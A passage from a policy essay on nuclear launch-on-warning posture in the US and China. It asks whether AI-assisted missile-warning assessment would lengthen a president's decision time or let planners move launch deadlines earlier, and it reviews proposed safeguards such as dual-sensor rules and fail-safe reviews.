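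The strongest reason for doubt is where the warheads are kept. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 were on missiles in January 2026 and that most of the others were in storage. This is consistent with the Pentagon's count of 100 loaded silos, because a silo can hold a missile without a warhead. But launching an unarmed missile on warning would be pointless. The Pentagon also reports that corruption in procurement led to faulty lids on some silos, and Zhang finds limits in the force's readiness. According to an analysis by Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy whom Cheng cites, Chinese launch exercises assume that the country has already suffered a nuclear strike and radioactive contamination.

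The silos may have a second use, because an attacker who does not know which of the 320 contain missiles has to aim at all of them, as with Carter's shelters. China could therefore benefit from the silos even if it plans to ride out an attack. If China loaded and armed nearly all of them, that explanation would be weaker and the Pentagon's stronger.

The Chinese government says its policy of never using nuclear weapons first is unchanged. Launching on an accurate warning might be consistent with that policy, since the other side would have fired first. But if China launched on a false alarm, it would break its promise without meaning to.

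American officials first wanted warning mainly for other purposes, and planners later found that they could use the same minutes to launch missiles. The order was different in China, where an official defence paper of 2015 already listed early warning and rapid response together as ways to help the nuclear force survive, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026). The paper came out five years before work began on the silo fields, which suggests that Chinese leaders wanted sensors partly so that they could react faster.

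Richter and Tom also find that Chinese military writers give more attention to speed than to false alarms. A 2020 textbook treats fast reaction and land-based missiles on high alert as requirements for the force, and hardly mentions the danger of a mistake. They add that an official at a missile research institute won praise for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. By contrast, the American Joint Chiefs added a check in June 1980 that used up warning time, but they did so after two false attacks had appeared on their screens. China has no comparable alarm on the public record.

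Some Chinese experts worry about this. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom read this as an indirect criticism of China's own plans. They suspect China does not require two separate kinds of sensor to agree before a launch, though they admit that nobody outside China can say so with much confidence.

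### Why the American option outlasted the Cold War

The Soviet Union, whose missiles the United States had feared would destroy its silos, collapsed in 1991, but the United States kept the Minuteman force on alert and launch under attack in its plans. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush said that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch". Barack Obama, as president, called for a smaller role for launch under attack. According to the National Security Archive, neither changed the posture, perhaps because they wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon.

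The Archive offers that only as a possibility. Cheng gives two official reasons, drawing on a 2015 State Department statement. The first is that prompt launch helps the missiles survive, which was also the argument in the 1970s. That argument still had some force, because Russia still had enough warheads to attack the silos. But a surprise attack seemed much less likely than in 1979, and American submarines remained just as hard to find.

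The other reason is that taking missiles off alert could make a crisis worse. If tension rose, a president would have to decide whether to put them back on alert, and Moscow might mistake doing so for preparation to attack. Each side could then rush to get its missiles back on alert before the other. This argument applies only to a country that already has an alert force, so Carter's advisers could not have used it to justify creating one. But it gives a government a reason to keep a posture it might not choose if starting again.

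The re-alerting argument also concerns the missiles' alert status, not the plan for using them. A president could leave Minuteman ready to fire and still order planners to remove the option to launch before impact, or at least to stop rehearsing it as a likely choice. Nobody would then need to re-alert anything in a crisis. The argument is therefore a better reply to Bush's complaint about keeping missiles on alert than to Obama's about relying on launch before impact.

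The desire to destroy urgent military targets quickly probably also helped to preserve the option of launch on warning. That desire was not specific to the Soviet Union, and the Archive notes that planners applied the same category to targets in China. Once the silos, satellites and trained crews were in place, keeping the option cost little, and removing it would have required a president to overrule the people who ran the system. Satellites contributed to the option's survival in 2000 and 2013 only by continuing to work.

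### What is left of the absorption claim

Better warning permitted launch on warning only in the sense that it made the policy more practical and easier to defend. It was not strictly necessary. A president with radar and fast crews could have launched Minuteman missiles before impact, but on worse evidence and with only a few minutes to decide.

Better warning did not by itself cause launch on warning. The forces that operated silos, bombers and submarines used the same warning in different ways, and the Soviet Union probably never came to rely on launching before impact, even once its satellites worked. Governments used warning to prepare for a faster launch when they feared losing missiles they thought they needed and when other ways of protecting them were slow, expensive or unwelcome.

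The claim about deliberation is partly right. A president who chose to launch under attack had only minutes to decide, however good the satellites were. But he could still ride out the attack, so the option to launch before the first warhead landed did not formally take time away from him. No false alarm ever tested how free he would have been to forgo that option when his missiles seemed about to be destroyed and his officers were trained to expect an order.

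## What does the precedent imply for automated assessment?

The satellites of the 1970s could report a missile launch ten minutes or more before radar could. According to the published timetables, much of that time went into finding out what kind of attack was coming. Artificial intelligence might now shorten that work. The president could then have longer to decide, or the military could ask for the decision sooner.

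### The case for more time

The hopeful argument is that faster assessment would leave the president more of the half hour to decide. Higgins (2025) writes in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* that quick and accurate AI tools could give more time to leaders who may have less than 20 minutes to decide on retaliation.

Much of the time saved would come from sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is in flight. Computers already process American infrared and radar data. Austin Long, a former Joint Staff official, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could assess an attack faster by comparing those data with records of earlier launches. It could also quickly add intelligence about how ready an adversary's nuclear forces are. Long accepts that AI could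 raise a false alarm, but thinks the risk is probably modest compared with the existing system's. He gives no error rate for either.

Software might also save time by dismissing false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Agahi expects that AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and flag sensor readings that look faulty.

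Such a program might not have ended the alarm of June 1980 much sooner. Officers doubted their screens within minutes, and if Podvig is right, the alarm continued because of their checklists.

The Pentagon is seeking such tools. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request with a deadline of 24 September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit asks companies for software that combines radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software must show its confidence level and the sources of its data. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the aim as reducing the confusion of missile defense.

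Outsiders disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, think it very likely that integration has begun. They point out that in 2025 Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, included a section on AI in its annual statement to Congress for the first time. They also cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the government's nuclear laboratories, but that work is research and risk testing, far removed from missile warning.

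Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some nuclear work continued, for example on cybersecurity. The argument about saved minutes is therefore mostly about systems that governments might build.

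### The case that the time goes into speed

American officers often emphasize speed when they discuss AI in nuclear command. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, quotes Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at the Air Force command responsible for bombers and ICBMs, who called speed "probably the most critical thing". In the same month, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" but remain subordinate to human authority.

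Cotton had given an example a few months earlier, saying that he would rather take a couple of minutes than a couple of hours to answer a president who asked for a new military option. In a launch on warning, the president would choose from plans prepared in advance, so there would be no such wait. The wait would occur in a slower crisis, where it gives the president time to reconsider or telephone the other side. A speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in February 2026 similarly argued that a slow response can help calm a nuclear crisis. But the president doesn't have to decide faster just because the staff works faster.

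The requirements for the new tools also favour speed. The Defense Innovation Unit wants information displayed within five seconds of arrival, preferably within two. It wants the results to go both to people and directly into automated command systems. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, says AI must connect tracking systems with interceptors to counter faster and more manoeuvrable missiles. In late 2025 and early 2026 it signed agreements with twelve companies for orbiting interceptors, which are meant to be able to hit a missile while its engine is still burning.

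Speed makes sense for that job, because the engine burns for only a few minutes. Mistakenly launching an interceptor would also do much less harm than mistakenly launching an ICBM, as Nixon's staff argued in favour of Safeguard. The danger is that the military builds a warning picture for machines that react in seconds and later uses it to advise a president. The Federation of American Scientists calls this "function creep" and recommends fresh tests and approval whenever a tool moves to a more sensitive job.

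The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes how the process might end, with decisions moving so fast that people have to rely on AI to keep up. Amoroso and colleagues had feared that checking the software would use up the saved minutes, but in this scenario there would be no time to check it at all. Shanahan agrees that the benefits of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions include better early warning, but concludes that the risks probably outweigh them.

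All this shows that the military wants speed and that informed people are worried about it. But the absorption claim would predict an earlier deadline for a president's order, and none of this evidence shows that anyone has set one.

### How far the comparison with satellites goes

AI cannot speed up detection as much as DSP did, because satellites already report a launch within about two minutes. Chambers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that even perfect detection "would buy only additional seconds or minutes".

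AI would mainly affect the time between the first report and an agreed assessment. Computers already do part of the assessment. Saltini and colleagues describe systems that calculate a missile's path and point of impact as soon as sensors report a launch. People spend the rest of that time partly conferring and partly waiting for the warheads to rise above the horizon, where radar can detect them. Software can shorten the discussion but not the wait for radar detection.

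Not waiting for radar would therefore save the most time. The United States requires two independent kinds of sensor to detect a threat before it treats the threat as real. If leaders trusted software enough to act on satellite data alone, they would gain about ten minutes but lose their best protection against a mistake. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders preferred to wait for radar and then for explosions.

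How faster assessment affects a leader's deadline depends on the country's existing plans. The United States already has a launch-under-attack option, and faster assessment would not necessarily change that option's deadline.

Leaders who plan to ride out an attack don't have to decide before the missiles land. If slow or unreliable assessment has kept them from planning to launch on warning, better software could remove that obstacle and so give them that deadline for the first time. China is the most relevant case because it may not have settled on a posture, though software would make little difference while most of its warheads stay in storage.

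Trust in a warning system matters as well as its speed. Officials expected satellites to give few false alarms, and this helped make launch on warning a respectable subject around 1970. Software with a reputation for accuracy could do the same elsewhere. It would probably most influence governments that already feared losing their missiles, as the American government did.

Showing that the software deserved that trust would be hard. In 1979 and early 1980, American duty officers held about 100 conferences a year on possible threats to North America. If software wrongly confirmed one in every thousand of these threats, it would produce a false confirmation about once every ten years. If the chance of a real attack were one in a thousand each year, false confirmations would outnumber real ones by about 100 to one.

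To bring those odds down to even, the software would have to make no more than one such mistake in 100,000 cases. At 100 cases a year, testers relying on real events would wait about a thousand years to see one. They could use simulated attacks instead, but then the result would depend on how well the simulation resembled a war that has never happened. Higgins makes the same criticism of the available training data. Software also changes with each update, so a good record for one version is weaker evidence about the next than a satellite's record is about the same satellite a year later.

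Fusion would also make some errors harder to notice. In 1979 and 1980, officers found the faults by comparing NORAD's reports with data directly from the sensors. If every command post displays the same fused picture, a software error will appear on every screen, and the agreement will look like confirmation. A record of the underlying data would help officers notice the error if they had time to read it.

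Software will not change missile flight times. AI might do more for damaged communications. Neuman wants it to choose the fastest and most secure route for an order, and Long thinks it could help rebuild connections after an attack. But some links would have to survive, along with someone authorized to use them. In the three-and-a-half-minute attack that the Pentagon studied in 1981, a better choice of route would not have helped much.

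AI may matter more for finding nuclear forces than for assessing missile warnings. Shanahan warns that it could help an adversary find submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers, which governments now count on to survive an attack. A government that no longer trusted them to survive would have the same reason to plan an early launch that Washington had in the 1970s, even if its warning software never changed.

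### Three saved minutes

OTA's imaginary attack of 1981 can illustrate what might happen to time saved by software. The detailed assessment is ready at minute 15, the president gives the order at minute 20, and the warheads land at minute 30. This example assumes that minute 20 is the deadline and that software makes the assessment three minutes faster. BMEWS would first report an attack between minutes 12 and 15, so three minutes is probably close to the most that software could save if leaders still waited for radar.

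The effect on the president follows from one more subtraction:

*Change in decision time = minutes saved in assessment − minutes by which the deadline moves forward*

| Case | Assessment ready | Order due | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA's timetable | Minute 15 | Minute 20 | 5 minutes |
| Faster assessment, same deadline | Minute 12 | Minute 20 | 8 minutes |
| Faster assessment, deadline 3 minutes earlier | Minute 12 | Minute 17 | 5 minutes |
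| Faster assessment, deadline 5 minutes earlier | Minute 12 | Minute 15 | 3 minutes |
| Country that gives up ride-out for launch on warning | Minute 12 | Minute 20 | 8 minutes, instead of hours or longer |

If the deadline stays the same, the president gains all three minutes, or 60 per cent more time. If it moves three minutes earlier, the launch crews get the extra time to launch their missiles instead. The president might not notice, because the staff would still present an assessment and say that five minutes remained.

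Planners could have sensible reasons for making the president's deadline earlier. They might want crews to check the order more carefully, or want the missiles clear of the silos before submarine warheads could explode overhead. The Air Force once gave its launch crews five extra minutes, and a change of that size would leave a president with less time to decide than before the software arrived.

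The same eight minutes are a gain for an American president and a loss for a leader who could previously have waited.

### The Institute for Defense Analyses study

In 2018 the House of Representatives sought a study of the benefits and risks of reducing the role of launch under attack. After a compromise with the Senate, the law instead asked for a study of ways to give the president more time. For that study, Chambers and colleagues at the federally funded Institute for Defense Analyses conducted 33 interviews with experts, held a workshop and tested their ideas in two table-top exercises.

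They identified four ways to relieve the time pressure on a president:

- increase the time available for gathering information and deliberating
- make better use of whatever time there is
- reduce the perceived need to decide quickly
- remove the option of deciding quickly, in some or all circumstances

Faster warning software is a way to increase the time available. The study predicted little benefit from doing so, because a missile's flight time sets the limit, but it made an exception for an attack aimed at the president, when a few extra minutes might allow an escape. A president who expects to survive has less reason to order a launch at once. Using those minutes to evacuate could therefore give the president much longer to decide, a possibility that the absorption claim leaves out. The study also suggested that the United States could put more effort into preventing false alarms and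 protecting the warning system from cyberattack.

Chambers and colleagues assumed that leaders could use time saved by better sensors to consult advisers and compare options. They advised that the emergency conference should not pressure a president to decide, but they proposed no rule to stop the military from using the saved time for something else.

The study argued that preparation offered the most benefit for the least money. Senior officials who might advise a president often know little about nuclear procedures, so it recommended regular exercises and a crisis handbook. Since presidents are hard to schedule, a former elected official could play the president in the exercises. Such preparation would help with any warning system, though officials who have rehearsed a quick decision may come to see quick decisions as normal.

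The study also strongly emphasized forces and command links that could survive an attack, so that a president would lose less by waiting. According to the study, intelligence gathered before a launch was likely to help more than better missile sensors, and a mistaken report would do limited harm because it would trigger planning, not a strike. AI may help by searching for unusual movements of nuclear forces hours or days ahead. Yet the study also listed the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before their use among the benefits of prompt launch. A president who learned of a coming attack could then face a new deadline for deciding whether to strike first.

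The study rejected giving up prompt launch. It argued that an adversary planning to destroy American missiles must worry that the missiles will have left their silos before the attack arrives. It also called such an attack the least likely of the situations it examined, and described American forces as highly survivable. A critic could fairly reply that giving up an option of so little use would lose little. The study's answer is that the country's existence would be at stake, so even a small contribution to deterrence is worth keeping.

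How convincing that is depends on how much one thinks the submarines already deter. The study was not a full review of nuclear posture. Most of the people it consulted had worked in or around the existing system, and it acknowledged that later research should include more former political leaders.

### Rules that could protect the time

The most direct rule would be to stop planning to launch before impact, so that there would be no deadline for software to bring forward. Chambers and colleagues object that announcing the change would weaken deterrence, and that adversaries would probably discover a secret change. They also repeat the objection about re-alerting in a crisis and add that crews would get out of practice, but neither problem arises if the missiles stay ready and only the plan changes.

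A milder rule would keep the option but set a deadline for the order that planners could not move earlier without the president's approval. The president would then at least know if planners were taking minutes away from the decision. But an adversary could still shorten the time by moving submarines closer, and exercises might teach the staff to expect an answer well before the deadline. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a broader rule against designs that automatically compress deliberation in a crisis, which Congress would enforce through oversight and reporting requirements.

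Governments could also keep the requirement for two independent kinds of sensor, however good the software becomes. But the sensors may not survive until they are needed. Chambers and colleagues expect that Russia would be most likely to attempt a disarming strike during a war in which it had already damaged American warning systems. A strict rule might then prevent any launch before impact. If commanders could waive the rule, they would be most tempted to do so when the evidence was weakest. A strict rule is much less of a drawback for a country prepared to ride out the attack.

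Another possibility is to let software flag an alarm as possibly false but never confirm one without separate human and sensor checks. This would use AI to remove false tracks, the kind of work Northrop Grumman was developing. It would also make dismissing a real attack more likely, and an adversary who understood the filter could try to disguise missiles as something harmless. Bombers and an evacuating president would suffer most from a missed warning, so they might have to move in response to the unfiltered alarm.

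Higgins suggests running several algorithms trained on different data and making sure the warning system can work without AI. But so little relevant data exists that the algorithms might share blind spots, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it appeared. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He recognises that nobody may have time in a crisis to ask how AI shaped the advice, so disclosure would be most useful well beforehand.

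Measures that help forces and leaders survive an attack address the reason for rushing a decision. Chambers and colleagues call a mobile ICBM the most straightforward way to make American forces significantly more survivable. The Obama administration considered one specifically to give the president more time, but decided to replace Minuteman with another silo-based missile. A mobile missile would be expensive and politically unpopular, and AI that could track launchers would reduce its value. Sending more submarines to sea in a crisis would be quicker, though an adversary might see this as preparation for an attack.

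One complication with better command links is that a leader who wants retaliation to be certain, but does not trust any successor, might leave it to software. Long thinks the Soviet Union did something like this with Perimeter, a system he says could enable a launch without further action by leaders once certain conditions were met. Podvig disputes that it ever worked automatically.

Finally, someone has to check whether these rules work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes periodic, independent reviews of how nuclear systems could fail, extended to cover AI. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing people and software together under realistic conditions. In such a test, officials could measure absorption directly by running the same simulated attack with and without the software and recording when the assessment reached the person playing the president and when the staff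 began asking for an order. The results would probably be secret and might not hold after the next software update, and the players would know the attack was simulated.
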